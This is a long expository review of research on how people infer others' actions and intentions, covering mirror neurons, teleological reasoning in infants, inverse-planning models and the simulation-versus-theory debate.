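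In a second experiment, one of the participants carried out an instructed action while a video showed an action that was sometimes different. When the participant could ignore the video, Bougou and colleagues found no trace of the observed action in either the superior parietal lobule or the motor cortex. When the participant had to answer a question about the video afterwards, units in the superior parietal lobule did represent the observed action, but those in the motor cortex still did not. This result, though from only one person, counts against the idea that mirroring is automatic. Iacoboni and colleagues did not test people who had something else to do while watching.

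### Disrupting the motor system

If observers need motor areas to understand actions, disrupting those areas should make actions harder to understand. Hickok notes that disrupting F5 in monkeys had impaired their grasping, but nobody had reported that it also made them worse at perceiving actions. Rizzolatti and Laila Craighero replied that the experiment isn't feasible because the mirror system covers several areas on both sides of the brain, and damaging all of it would cause so many other problems that the result would be hard to interpret.

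Thompson and colleagues tried this on 36 volunteers, using magnetic pulses as Patri and colleagues had. In each trial, a volunteer read a short phrase, then saw a still picture of a hand miming an action and said whether the two matched. Some phrases described the action, such as "to turn", and others the intention, such as "to open". The same pictures appeared with both kinds of phrase, so differences in objects or movements could not explain the results. A control task used pictures of household appliances, such as a fan shown with "to rotate" or "to cool".

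The researchers gave two pulses during each picture, either to the left inferior frontal gyrus, one of the main areas with mirror properties, or to the top of the head as a comparison. Volunteers took an average of 885 milliseconds to respond to the hands with frontal stimulation, compared with 788 in the comparison condition. The difference for appliances was smaller and not statistically significant. Frontal stimulation slowed judgements about actions and intentions by similar amounts, and the volunteers it slowed most on actions were generally also slowed most on intentions.

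Thompson and colleagues conclude that the frontal area helps people identify the action, and that people must do this before they can identify the intention. Their results fit this explanation well, but would also fit one in which the area contributes to both judgements at once, for instance by analysing the shape of the hand. When the researchers controlled statistically for the effect on actions, they found no separate effect on intentions, though they describe the evidence for its absence as only anecdotal. Under either explanation, the experiment gives no reason to think that the area does anything special for intentions.

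Thompson and colleagues then scanned 37 people doing the same tasks. They first located 21 regions that were active both when a person acted and when the person watched someone else act. When people were identifying actions, nine of these regions responded more to the task with hands than to the one with appliances. None of the 21 responded more to intentions than to actions. The researchers had also located 28 regions with mentalising tasks, such as answering questions about why someone was acting or reading stories about false beliefs. Only four of these responded more to intentions than to actions, but this effect was consistent with the results of the stimulation experiment.

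Patri and colleagues' experiment seems to suggest the opposite, because stimulating a parietal area with mirror properties made people worse at telling a reach to drink from a reach to pour. But Patri and colleagues showed moving hands, whose movement was the only clue to the intention. Thompson and colleagues used still pictures to exclude such clues, and stimulated only the frontal area, where Patri and colleagues had found no significant effect either. A parietal area may therefore help people to read intentions from kinematics, while people rely on mentalising regions when there are no kinematic clues. Testing this would require stimulating both kinds of region in the same people, with both moving and still images.

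### People who cannot make the movement

Someone born without arms has no motor program for playing the guitar, so direct matching should fail when that person watches a guitarist. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* explains that if people without the relevant motor experience do as well as everyone else on a task, simulation cannot be necessary for it.

Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016), in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, ran eight experiments with people born with absent or severely shortened arms. With some variation between individuals, the participants perceived, predicted, understood and remembered arm actions as efficiently as other people. People tend to see a moving arm slightly further along than it is, unless the further position would be awkward for a body to reach. Researchers had taken this bias as a sign of motor simulation,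 but the participants showed this bias too, even though they could not have simulated the movement.

Vannuscorps and Caramazza later became less sure that motor simulation contributes nothing. In *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (2023), they compared eight people born without arms, five of whom they had tested before, with 27 people with typical limbs. In one task, participants watched clips of an actress miming actions such as playing the guitar. The first clip of each action lasted a third of a second and later ones were progressively longer, and participants tried to name the action after each clip. Those born without arms did at least as well as the others, needing a median of 4.3 clips compared with 4.7.

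In another task, participants saw only 12 dots on an actor's body, as in Johansson's films. They watched 20 actions that depended on the arms and 20 that depended mainly on the legs. The seven participants who lacked only arms recognised a median of 10 arm actions and 18 leg actions, while the comparison group recognised 14 and 17. An eighth participant, who had neither arms nor legs, did worse than the comparison group on both kinds of action. Both groups recognised almost all of the same arm actions in ordinary video, so the difficulty came from seeing them as dots.

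Vannuscorps and Caramazza suggest that people normally recognise a familiar action by matching what they see to a stored visual description. When this fails, people may rehearse the movement in their own motor system, which keeps it in memory a little longer and gives them more time to identify it. Vannuscorps and Caramazza compare this rehearsal to lip-reading, which helps people follow speech in a noisy room but is unnecessary in a quiet one.

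The participants may have developed unusually good vision for actions to make up for what they could not do. If so, people with typical limbs might still rely on simulation. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* reports similar results for people born with facial paralysis and acknowledges the same possibility. But compensation would not easily explain why some people still recognise actions after losing their motor abilities as adults. Vannuscorps and Caramazza describe a patient, J.R., whose premotor, motor and parietal areas gradually wasted away. Over three years J.R. had more and more trouble performing actions but recognised them as quickly and accurately as healthy people. Other patients with motor disorders do have trouble recognising actions, but their brain damage usually extends beyond the motor system.

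These studies mostly test how people identify actions. The 2016 experiments come closer to testing how people infer intentions, since participants also had to infer what someone was thinking, or what would probably happen next, from the way the person moved. They could do this without simulating the movement. These findings don't count against the deliberate simulation that Heal and Goldman described, in which people imagine having someone else's beliefs and desires, since a person born without arms can imagine being thirsty as well as anyone else can.

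### Understanding "from the inside"

Rizzolatti and the philosopher Corrado Sinigaglia accept that people can recognise some actions by sight alone. For example, people can see that a dog is barking even though they have no motor program for barking like a dog. But they think this kind of recognition only lets the observer label the action. In their view, when the observer could perform the action, the mirror system provides an understanding of it "from the inside". Someone who has never played a saxophone can tell that a musician is playing one, but a saxophonist understands the playing as something they could do themselves.

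Rizzolatti and Sinigaglia argue that the motor system is well suited to understanding observed actions because it represents goals. In one experiment, monkeys learned to pick things up with ordinary pliers, which close when the hand closes, and with reversed pliers, which close when the hand opens. Cells in F5 fired at the same stage of the grasp with both, although the fingers were moving in opposite directions. They doubt that a purely visual area could generalise across actions that look so different. However, Chatzimichail and colleagues cite a study in which 71% of neurons in the ventral premotor cortex responded selectively to the type of grip, while only 13% represented the goal alone. The motor system seems to represent goals, but usually together with the details of the movement.

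Rizzolatti and Sinigaglia make a narrower claim about intentions than their critics sometimes suggest. They use "motor intention" for the aim of a short sequence of acts, such as grasping food in order to eat it. This aim goes beyond the grasp itself, but they distinguish it from a person's reasons, which they think an observer may have to infer in some other way. They do not claim that mirror neurons could enable the guest to tell whether the woman is thirsty or nervous.

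Hickok concludes that the theory fails even as an account of how people understand actions. Cecilia Heyes and Caroline Catmur reach a more moderate conclusion in *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?* (2022), based on brain scans, brain stimulation and studies of patients. They think areas with mirror neurons help with the low-level processing of actions, such as telling one type of grip from another, but not with inferring intentions. Thompson and colleagues' experiments support this view, though Patri and colleagues' result suggests that "low-level" processing may sometimes include linking a grip to what the person will do next.

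The disagreement depends partly on whether understanding from the inside affects what an observer can do. If it is supposed to improve people's ability to recognise ordinary actions or predict their outcomes, the performance of the people born without arms is strong evidence against it. If it is only a matter of what observing feels like, those people may well lack it, but then it does not help explain how anyone identifies an intention. A saxophonist, for example, may hear much more in a performance than other people do without knowing why the musician is playing in the street at midnight.

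### Where mirror neurons come from

According to the theory of associative sequence learning, mirror neurons are a product of experience rather than an adaptation for understanding others. An infant begins with weak and unsystematic connections between cells that respond to the sight of actions and cells that produce them. Whenever the infant watches its own hand close, a visual cell and a motor cell are active together, and the connection between them grows stronger. Eventually the sight of anyone's hand closing is enough on its own to activate the motor cell, which has then become a mirror neuron.

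If this is right, unusual experience should produce unusual mirror responses, and a short period of practice has been found to partly reverse the usual ones. *Learning to understand others' actions* describes experiments in which Catmur and colleagues trained people to move their index finger when they saw a little finger move, and vice versa. Afterwards, when they only watched a little finger move, the part of the motor cortex that controls the index finger became more active. In another experiment, people practised lifting a foot when they saw a hand lift, and a hand when they saw a foot lift. Parts of the premotor and parietal cortex that respond more to the sight of hands in people with ordinary training then responded more to the sight of feet.

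Heyes and Catmur think later research has confirmed the importance of this kind of learning. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, researchers still debate whether genes guide it, for example by making some connections easier to learn than others.

Mirror neurons could contribute to understanding even if they acquire their properties through learning, although some researchers have taken the learning account to rule this out. How an ability arises does not determine what people can use it for. Reading is learned, and the brain did not evolve for it, yet people learn a great deal from books. The motor response to an observed grasp could similarly become useful once experience had produced it. Predictive coding, for example, needs connections between goals, movements and how those movements look, but these can be innate or learned. An evolutionary origin would not show that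 mirror neurons contribute to understanding either, since natural selection might have favoured them for some other reason, such as controlling one's own hands.

Hickok used the finger experiment to make a different argument. He reasoned that if mirror responses supported understanding, people with reversed responses should have confused the two fingers, and presumably they had not. But Catmur and colleagues had not tested this, and nobody else had by the time *Learning to understand others' actions* appeared in 2010. The participants were very unlikely to mistake one finger for the other in plain view, but they might have become slightly slower or less accurate with movements shown only as dots, which the people born without arms had trouble with.

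## Inferring goals by asking what would be rational

The main rival to simulation starts from the goal instead of the movement. On this view, the guest at the dinner table asks what goal would make it sensible for the woman to reach for the glass, given where everything is and what else she could have done. He can answer this without copying her movement. Supporters of this view think the activity in observers' motor systems follows from understanding the action and helps the observer predict what comes next.

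### Which comes first, the copy or the goal

Gergely Csibra argued for this order in *Action mirroring and action understanding* (2007), using the example of eating an apple. A person can bring the apple to the mouth or the mouth to the apple. To bring the apple to the mouth, the person can grasp it by hand or pick it up with a fork. To grasp it, the person can reach from above or from the side, using the whole hand or only the thumb and a finger. Each step serves the one described before it, and there is usually another way to achieve the same thing.

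Csibra asks at what level direct matching would occur. If the brain copies only the grip and the path of the hand, the observer still does not know whether the person will eat the apple, give it away or throw it in the bin. If the brain activates a program for eating, it must already have identified the action as eating, so matching cannot be how it discovered the goal.

Csibra applies this dilemma to Fogassi and colleagues' experiment on grasping to eat and grasping to place. The monkeys' parietal cells may have been responding to small differences between the two grasps, in which case the experiment does not show that the monkeys understood the intention. If the cells were instead responding to the purpose, which the monkeys could tell from the food and the container, the experiment does not show that copying the movement produced the understanding.

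The first half of the dilemma looks weaker now than it did in 2007. Cavallo and colleagues have since measured differences between how people grasp an object to drink and how they grasp it to pour. An accurate copy of a grasp could therefore help to reveal which action will follow, though viewers seem to make little use of these differences.

Csibra proposes that the observer first interprets the action outside the motor system, in terms of the highest-level goal available, and that the motor system then works out how to achieve that goal. This would explain why many mirror neurons respond to actions that only loosely match the monkey's own. Some cells that fire when a monkey grasps with its hand also fire when it sees someone grasp with the mouth. After monkeys had spent two months watching people pick up food with sticks, some of their mirror neurons responded to that sight, although the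 monkeys had never learned to use a stick. In both cases, the observed action has the same goal as the monkey's own action but involves a different movement.

The motor response can also precede the observed action. In one experiment, people watched a hand bend and straighten at the wrist in a steady rhythm. The excitability of their own wrist muscles rose and fell at the same rate, but about 160 milliseconds ahead of the hand. They could anticipate the movement from its regular rhythm, without inferring any goal, so Csibra concludes that the motor system uses whatever information lets it anticipate a movement.

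Jacob reached a similar view in 2008. He thinks that mirror neurons act as an inverse model, taking an intention that the observer has already attributed and computing the motor command that would carry it out. The observer can then predict the other person's next movement. As evidence, Jacob cites Iacoboni and colleagues' teacup experiment, in which the frontal area responded much more strongly to grasping a cup to drink than to grasping it to clear up. Viewers could report both intentions equally easily, which is hard to explain if that area was responsible for identifying them.

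*The tuning-fork model of human social cognition* (Jacob, 2009) adds that being able to make a movement is neither sufficient nor necessary for a mirror response. Monkeys can make the movements of a mimed grasp, but their mirror neurons do not respond when they see one. Some of these neurons do respond to tools the monkeys cannot use. Jacob suggests that mirroring may be a by-product of mindreading.

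These arguments are stronger against direct matching than against the schemes of Wolpert, Oztop and their colleagues, in which the observer starts with several possible goals and tests each by predicting the movement. Csibra accepts that predicting a movement lets the observer check and revise a guess about the goal, and he cites Oztop and colleagues' model as an example. So on his account the motor system could still help choose between guesses, which is a large part of identifying an intention, but it could not supply them.

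### Efficient shapes and impossible arms

If the goal comes from outside the motor system, the observer needs some other way to judge how likely an action would be given each goal. This is the likelihood in Bayes' rule, and Csibra lists three possible sources for it. The observer may have learned from experience that certain actions and outcomes go together. He may put the goal into his own motor system and see what movement it produces, which is simulation. Or he may assume that people achieve their goals in the most efficient way the situation allows, so the more efficiently an action would achieve a goal, the more likely the person is to have that goal. Csibra and György Gergely call this last method teleological reasoning. It need not be conscious or involve any thought about mental states.

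The best-known evidence that infants reason in this way comes from an experiment that Gergely, Csibra and colleagues published in 1995. They repeatedly showed 12-month-olds an animation in which a circle jumped over an obstacle to reach another circle. Once the infants lost interest, the researchers showed them two new animations without the obstacle, one in which the circle jumped as before and one in which it went straight to its target. Infants tend to look longer at things they do not expect, and these infants looked longer at the jump, even though they had already seen it many times. A control group that had first watched the circle jump with nothing in its way did not show the same expectation. So the infants seem to have expected the circle to take an efficient path if it had behaved efficiently before.

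Later experiments extended the finding to younger infants, other animations and other kinds of agent. In one, 6-month-olds applied the same expectation to a person walking. It is hard to see how infants could do this by simulating the movement, since a circle has no limbs and 6-month-olds cannot walk.

Victoria Southgate, Csibra and a colleague tested the idea in an experiment published in 2008. Infants aged 6 to 8 months watched a hand reach round an obstacle to fetch a ball. The researchers then added a second obstacle, which made the reach impossible for a real arm. In one video the hand pushed the new obstacle out of the way and then fetched the ball. In another the forearm bent into an S shape to get round both obstacles. The infants' looking times suggested that they found the bending arm more consistent with the earlier reach, presumably because it got to the ball in a single step.

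Young infants may not know that forearms are rigid. But if they had interpreted the reach by simulating it with their own arms, the snaking movement should have been the harder one to understand. The result doesn't rule out a more abstract simulation, in which an infant plans how to get to the ball without considering how arms work.

In another experiment that Csibra describes, fifteen-month-olds watched a woman pretend to pour from an empty bottle into one of two empty cups. They looked longer when she then pretended to drink from the other cup. Infants of this age cannot pour from a bottle and do not yet pretend in this way themselves, so they probably relied on what they knew about bottles and cups.

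Jacob's example of infants who preferred a shape that helped a circle up a slope is now less secure. *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers* (2025), a replication across many laboratories, reports evidence against such a preference. But preferring a helper takes more than recognising its goal, so the failed replication is not direct evidence against the findings about efficiency.

### Sticky mittens

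Other experiments suggest that infants' own actions change how they see the actions of others. Most use a method that Amanda Woodward introduced in 1998. An infant repeatedly sees a hand reach for one of two toys, and then the toys swap places. If the infant looks longer when the hand goes to the old place but grasps the other toy, it probably saw the original reach as aimed at the toy, not the place. Nine-month-olds do this, and in some studies five-month-olds do too. Results with younger infants are mixed.

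In 2005 Jessica Sommerville and colleagues gave 3-month-olds mittens covered in Velcro, so that toys stuck to their hands before they had learned to grasp. *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* (Robson and Kuhlmeier, 2016) explains that these infants then expected an experimenter in the same mittens to keep reaching for the same toy. Infants who had no practice with the mittens, or had only watched other people use them, did not expect this.

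This result fits simulation theory, because practice gives the infant an action to simulate. But practice could also teach the infant a general fact, that people reach for objects in order to get them. Infants might learn this less well by watching, because they cannot control what they see and may pay less attention. *The sticky mittens paradigm*, a critical appraisal of this research, points out that most evidence linking infants' motor skills to their understanding of actions comes from descriptive or correlational studies. Infants who grasp early may differ from others in many ways.

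Later work suggests that practice helps but is not essential. Two studies by Gerson and Woodward in 2014 again found that untrained 3-month-olds looked equally long at both kinds of reach, while training with mittens produced the expectation. However, Woo and colleagues report in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (2023) that infants can infer the goal of a reach without any experience of reaching themselves.

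It is also less clear that infants use goals to predict where a hand will go next. An influential study had suggested that 11-month-olds look ahead to the toy a hand grasped before, even after the toys have swapped places. When several laboratories repeated the study for *Infants' perception of goal-directed actions* (2019), the infants looked ahead along the hand's old path instead. This does not refute Woodward's finding, because looking longer at a surprising reach and looking ahead to the next one may depend on different abilities. But the result makes it risky to assume that infants who notice a change of goal can also use the goal to anticipate a movement, as Csibra thinks adults do.

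To combine the two sets of findings, Southgate has proposed that infants first identify the goal from cues outside the motor system, such as efficiency, and then use the motor system to predict how someone will achieve it. Practice would improve the prediction by supplying a better template. This proposal fits the results with the animated circles and the snaking arm, but it does not easily explain why untrained 3-month-olds in the mitten studies seemed not to see a goal at all.

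### Switching on a light with a knee

Researchers can use unusual actions to separate inference from mirroring in adults. In 2007 Marcel Brass and colleagues scanned people who were watching someone operate a light switch with a knee. Sometimes the person's hands were full, which explained the odd choice, and sometimes they were free. When the context did not explain the action, activity was higher in areas that researchers associate with inferring reasons and mental states, including the superior temporal sulcus and part of the medial frontal cortex. Activity in areas with mirror properties did not differ.

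Brass and colleagues concluded that people understand actions in new situations mainly by inference. Their results suggest that working out why someone would use a knee depends on areas outside the mirror system. But the movement was much the same whether or not the hands were full, so mirror areas could have responded equally in both cases, and the comparison would not have detected their response. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that mentalising areas contribute to this understanding than that mirror areas don't.

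A related study by Liepelt, von Cramon and Brass varied how plausible it was for someone to lift a finger. *When context modulates the influence of action observation on language processing* cites it as support for the idea that mirror areas handle familiar actions and mentalising areas handle unusual ones. Unusual actions may also just attract more attention. In *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain*, apparently irrational actions produced more activity in regions that direct attention generally, and the evidence for a specific response in the superior temporal sulcus was inconclusive. Earlier studies had disagreed about that response.

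### The mathematics of inverse planning

People expect others to act efficiently, but that expectation alone does not explain how observers weigh one possible goal against another, or how they interpret a detour. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned the idea into a model that gives exact probabilities. The model infers a person's goal from their actions by reversing the process of planning, which finds the actions that would achieve a given goal most efficiently.

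The first step is to say how likely each action is if the agent has a particular goal:

P(action | goal, situation) = exp(β × value) / the sum of exp(β × value) for all available actions

In Baker and colleagues' model, the value of an action is minus the total expected cost of reaching the goal, so actions with a lower expected cost have a higher value. The number β measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. The agent chooses at random if β is zero and almost always chooses the best action if β is very large. In between, it usually does something sensible but sometimes makes a mistake or wanders.

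The second step is to apply Bayes' rule as in the grip example, with these probabilities as the likelihoods and the observer's initial expectations about the goal as the priors.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the woman gets up from the dinner table. The guest thinks she is equally likely to be going to the sideboard for more wine or to the garden door for some air. She can reach the sideboard in 4 steps by squeezing behind the chairs or in 6 by walking round the table. The door is 6 steps away by the first route and 5 by the second. Each step lowers utility by 1, and β is 1.

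She walks round the table. If she wanted the wine, she would take this route with probability exp(−6)/(exp(−4) + exp(−6)), or 0.12. If she wanted the door, she would take it with probability exp(−5)/(exp(−5) + exp(−6)), or 0.73. The probability that she is going to the door is therefore 0.73/(0.73 + 0.12), or about 0.86. If the guest thought she chose her routes more carelessly, with a β of 0.5, the probability that she is going to the door would be only 0.70. With a β of 3, it would be over 0.99.

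The guest can infer what she wants only because she could have taken another route. If someone had pushed the chairs against the wall, she would have had to walk round the table whatever she wanted, and the guest would have learned nothing from it. He also did not need to know how she moves her legs, so inverse planning suits Heider and Simmel's triangles, which have no muscles but can take a direct or an indirect path.

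However, inverse planning is no better than simulation at telling apart two goals that call for the same actions, such as those of the surgeon and the sadist in Jacob and Jeannerod's example.

### How well the model matches people's judgements

Baker and colleagues tested the model against people's judgements about simple mazes. In the first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move towards one of three marked places and were told the dot was an intelligent alien. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. The animation paused partway, and people rated how likely each destination was. In the second, another 16 people saw a longer stretch of the path and judged where the alien had been heading at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw an alien make up to four journeys and judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting place.

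The researchers compared three versions of inverse planning. The alien had one fixed goal in the first, could change goals in the second, and could have somewhere to stop on the way in the third. They also tested a simple rule based only on the latest movement, under which the alien's goal was wherever it had just headed. The table shows how closely each one's predictions correlated with people's average ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match.

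| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | New route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The best version of inverse planning matched people's judgements very closely in every experiment. The simple rule did almost as well in the first two, mainly because an agent taking the shortest path is usually heading towards its goal. The two models differed when an alien's last few steps fitted two places equally well. If the alien had earlier gone round the wall instead of through the gap, people thought it nearly twice as likely to be going to the place to which that was the shorter route as to the other, while the simple rule rated the two about the same. The third experiment separated the models most clearly, because people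 came to expect a detour when an alien had repeatedly gone out of its way to pass through the same spot.

No single version of the model did best in every experiment, so the model's success depends partly on choosing the right kind of goal. Baker and colleagues suggest that people choose whichever kind best explains what they have seen. In each experiment, the version that matched people's judgments best was also the one that made the aliens' paths most probable, which supports this suggestion. But participants knew from the start that the dot was an agent, and in the first two experiments they also knew its possible destinations. Like Cavallo and colleagues' viewers, they did not have to think of the possibilities themselves.

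Qian, Kryven and colleagues applied the method to real reaches in *Modeling human intention inference in continuous 3D domains by inverse planning* (2021). In their first experiment, 80 people watched someone reach for one of 18 objects on a table and guessed the target when the video paused. The researchers' model planned energy-saving movements for a simulated skeleton and compared them with the actual reach. In some conditions it predicted people's guesses slightly better than simple rules did, but only early in the reach. Once the hand was close to the target, extending the path of the wrist predicted their guesses increasingly well. People may not use inverse planning when an easier method is good enough.

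People also depart from the model in more complicated situations. *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations with Plan Predictability* (2018) gives an example in which a robot's movements should point to one door, but people may choose another because they favour goals that make the robot's plan easier to predict. The strength of this bias varied between people.

Researchers have since extended inverse planning from goals to other mental states. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) uses the same formula for choosing actions, but infers what an agent believes as well as what it wants. Unlike Baker and colleagues' original model, it can represent an agent that takes a long route because it does not know about a shorter one.

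### Whether inverse planning is itself simulation

The formula needs a value for each action, which the guest could calculate in two ways. He could use simulation, in the sense of reuse, by giving the woman's position and a possible goal to the system he uses to plan his own way round a table. Or, as in theory-theory, he could use a separate model of how people behave, including the rule that they usually take the shorter route.

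Baker and colleagues acknowledge that their model is compatible with both simulation and an intuitive theory of mind. They had set out to formalise such a theory, and Rebecca Saxe had argued against simulation in earlier work, but their results did not require a separate theory. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) describes the observer as imagining the agent's planning process, which could also fit either account.

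The word "simulate" adds to the confusion. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* presents inverse planning as a theory-based model, but in the same passage describes its planner as simulating how agents behave. Here "simulating" means only that the planner computes what an agent would do, whether or not the observer uses the same planner for himself. Similarly, Qian and colleagues gave their skeleton the actor's proportions and joint limits, so it models the person reaching, not the person watching. By contrast, the observer in *Sensorimotor Coarticulation in the Execution and Recognition of Intentional Actions* does simulate in the sense of reuse, because it tests possible actions from its own motor repertoire.

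Teleological reasoning is harder to classify. *The practical other* compares it with simulation and finds that both treat the other person as acting for good reasons. But a simulator imagines being in the other person's situation, while someone reasoning teleologically asks what the actual facts give that person reason to do. The guest could see, without pretending to be the woman, that the garden door is the sensible place to go when the room is hot. If he then used his own planner to work out the best way there, he would be combining teleological reasoning with simulation.

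A mixture of simulation and knowledge about the other person seems likely. To infer the goal of someone whose body or knowledge differs from his own, the guest would have to change what he puts into the planner. If he knew that the woman had a bad knee, he might treat squeezing behind the chairs as harder for her. The planning would still be simulation, but the adjustment would come from what he knows about her.

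### How to tell the two accounts apart

Baker and colleagues propose measuring how people plan their own actions in a situation, then checking whether this predicts how they interpret others in the same situation. Suppose one guest always squeezes behind the chairs to save two steps, while another dislikes squeezing and always walks round. If they interpret the woman's walk round the table using their own planners, the first should see it as strong evidence that she is going to the door, and the second as weak evidence, because he would have gone that way for the wine too. If they instead share a general theory of how people behave, they should agree.

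Mazes are poorly suited to detecting this difference, because most people would choose much the same route. Researchers would need a task that people plan in clearly different ways. Even then, a match between someone's own habits and how they interpret other people's actions would not be conclusive evidence of simulation. The second guest might have generalised from himself and concluded that most people dislike squeezing behind chairs. He would then be applying a theory that resembled his own planner.

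A stronger test would interfere with planning directly. If observers reuse their own planner, planning a route should interfere more with interpreting someone else's route than an equally demanding task that involves no planning. In *Is action understanding an automatic process?*, Thompson and colleagues loaded people's working memory while they identified actions and intentions, and concluded that both require cognitive as well as perceptual processing. This counts against a fully automatic mechanism, but it doesn't show whether people run a planner or apply a theory, since both could use working memory. A patient with brain damage who could no longer plan but still inferred other people's goals normally would be a problem for the reuse account, much as J.R. is for the idea that people need their motor system to recognise actions.

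Robson and Kuhlmeier describe an experiment with canes that may be the closest thing to a direct test so far. Ten-month-olds who had practised using a cane to pull a toy towards them were later sensitive to the goal of an adult who did the same, while infants who had watched someone else practise were not. The practice gave the first group a new way to reach a goal, and they seemed to use it to interpret the adult, as one would expect if people use their own planner to understand others. But the infants may also have learned more about canes by handling one, which would have helped them whichever method they used to interpret the adult.

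## Errors that come from using oneself as the model

An observer who uses himself as a model of another person will understand her only as far as she resembles him or he can correct for the differences. Every simulation account assumes this, whether the observer reuses his motor system, his route planner or his way of making decisions. Psychologists have tested the assumption by studying the mistakes people make about each other. Critics of simulation cite mistakes that people should not make if they consult their own minds, while its defenders cite the many times people treat others as copies of themselves.

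### When the model fits and when it doesn't

It is often safe to assume that other people are like oneself. The psychologist Paul Harris imagined asking someone to predict which sentences other English speakers would find ungrammatical. She would do very well just by reading each sentence and noticing how it sounded to her, and it would be strange to suppose she kept a second grammar for predicting other people. In *Second Thoughts on Simulation*, Stich and Nichols (1995) accept this example but distinguish it from simulating a decision, which they still doubt people do.

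Simulation can fail in three ways. First, the guest may start from the wrong inputs. Suppose he has tasted the wine and knows it is corked, but the woman has not tasted it. If he forgets that she doesn't know, he will not expect her to reach for it, and when she does, he may decide that she has poor taste in wine.

He may also have the right inputs but decide differently than she does. Perhaps she refills her glass out of habit whenever it is empty, while he first considers how he will feel in the morning. Or he may move differently from her, as when the woman's habitually high grip led him to think she was clearing the table.

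Reminding the guest that she has not tried the wine can correct his mistake about it. But more information about the wine would not help him account for her habit. He would have to learn something about how she makes decisions, and he would have to learn far more to simulate a machine unlike a person.

### The argument from error

In 1992 Stich and Nichols made the following argument against simulation:

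1. Someone who predicts a decision by running his own decision-making system does not rely on beliefs about how people decide.
2. If that system has a quirk that he has never noticed, his prediction should therefore reflect the quirk anyway, provided that he starts from the right inputs.
3. In fact, people often fail to predict quirks that they share, and predict what their mistaken beliefs about minds would lead them to expect.
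4. They must therefore be using those beliefs, at least in these cases.

One of their examples was an experiment by Ellen Langer on one-dollar lottery tickets. Some buyers chose their own ticket, and others took the one the seller handed them. When the seller tried to buy the tickets back, those who had not chosen asked for $1.96 on average, and those who had chosen asked for $8.67. Stich described the two situations to large classes of students, and almost none of them predicted that they would behave this way. The example is weaker than it looked, because when other psychologists tried to repeat the experiment, their results suggested that choice was not the whole explanation.

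Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment is more reliable evidence. He told participants to give a student increasingly strong electric shocks, and 26 out of 40 continued to the strongest shock. The student was an actor and the shocks were fake. Milgram had described the experiment in detail to 14 psychology students at Yale, and the most pessimistic of them predicted that 3 people in 100 would go that far.

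Saxe (2005) added in *Against simulation* that when people all make such errors in the same direction, they are probably applying the same theory. For example, many people think that someone who shoots out of a spiral waterslide will keep curving through the air, because they have a mistaken theory of motion. A person who tested the question with a scale model might measure carelessly, but the errors would fall on both sides of the right answer.

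Saxe thinks people share a flattering theory of the mind, in which beliefs mostly follow from a calm look at the facts. But people can also be too cynical. Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich asked husbands and wives how often they were responsible for good and bad events in their marriage, and how they thought their spouse would answer. They claimed similar amounts of credit and blame, but expected their spouse to claim more of the credit and less of the blame. Undergraduates who had never met the couples expected an even stronger bias.

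In an experiment by Ted Ruffman, a child and an adult sat in front of a round dish of red and green beads and a square dish of yellow ones. Someone moved a bead from the round dish into a bag, out of sight, and only the child learned that it was green. When asked what colour the adult thought it was, most four-year-olds said red. If they had simulated the adult correctly, they would have said that she didn't know, and if they had projected their own knowledge, they would have said green. Saxe thinks they were using the simple, false rule that anyone who doesn't know something gets it wrong.

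Nichols and Stich later took a milder view, suggesting in 2003 that people probably use simulation for the predictions they get right and something else for those they get wrong. Saxe disagrees, arguing that a rough theory is also right most of the time, which is why people keep using it. If she is right, accurate predictions are no better evidence for simulation than for theory.

### Whether faulty inputs explain the errors

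The second step of the argument applies only if people start from the right inputs, and most defenders of simulation reply that people don't. Harris made this reply about an experiment in which participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. The researchers told some participants that they were unusually good at this and others that they were unusually bad, then later explained that the feedback was false. The participants kept believing it anyway. When Stich and Nichols described the experiment to students, most of the students did not predict this. Harris pointed out that the participants had time to believe the feedback before learning the truth, whereas the students heard the whole story at once.

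If this reply is right, students should do better when they hear the story in two stages. Stich and Nichols tried this informally with a handful of students, and most still got it wrong. They also cite a stronger test by Günter Bierbrauer, who showed people a word-for-word re-enactment of a session in which one of Milgram's participants gave the maximum shock. The observers greatly underestimated how many others would obey, even when they had played the participant's part themselves.

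A defender of simulation theory could say that acting a part differs from being in the experiment. Stich and Nichols object that pretend inputs always differ from real ones in some way, so a defender who can choose the relevant difference afterwards can explain away any result. The defender would also have to explain why predictions based on imperfect inputs are usually right.

Short and Riggs (2016), in *Defending simulation theory against the argument from error*, try to specify in advance which difference between the simulator and the other person matters. They think people leave others' biases out of a simulation when they do not share the emotions that trigger those biases. Milgram's participants were under such strain that many laughed nervously and three had seizures, while the Yale students thought it over calmly. On this account, people who felt some of the same pressure should predict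 obedience better. Bierbrauer's result counts against this to the extent that his role-players felt pressure, but they may not have felt any.

The proposal works less well for cynicism. Short and Riggs point out that Kruger and Gilovich's couples overstated their share of bad events as well as good ones, probably because people remember their own actions more easily than their partner's. They suggest that the observers failed to simulate this quirk of memory. But someone who left it out of a simulation should have predicted that the couples would answer accurately. The observers instead predicted a different bias. When the researchers asked the undergraduates to explain their predictions, 83% said, for at least one activity, that people would want to make themselves look good. This explanation is a theory about people, and a gap in the observers' simulation does not explain where they got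 that theory.

Short and Riggs warn against assuming that people use a rule just because a rule describes what they do. They make a fair point about Ruffman's beads, and they offer another explanation of the children's answers. To simulate the adult, the child has to ignore that the bead is green. If the child is still suppressing "green" when it is time to answer, the only colour left is red. On their account, children should stop making the mistake as they get better at controlling what they suppress, whereas on Saxe's account they should stop when they learn that an ignorant person may guess correctly. Researchers could test the two accounts by giving some children each kind of training and seeing which helps.

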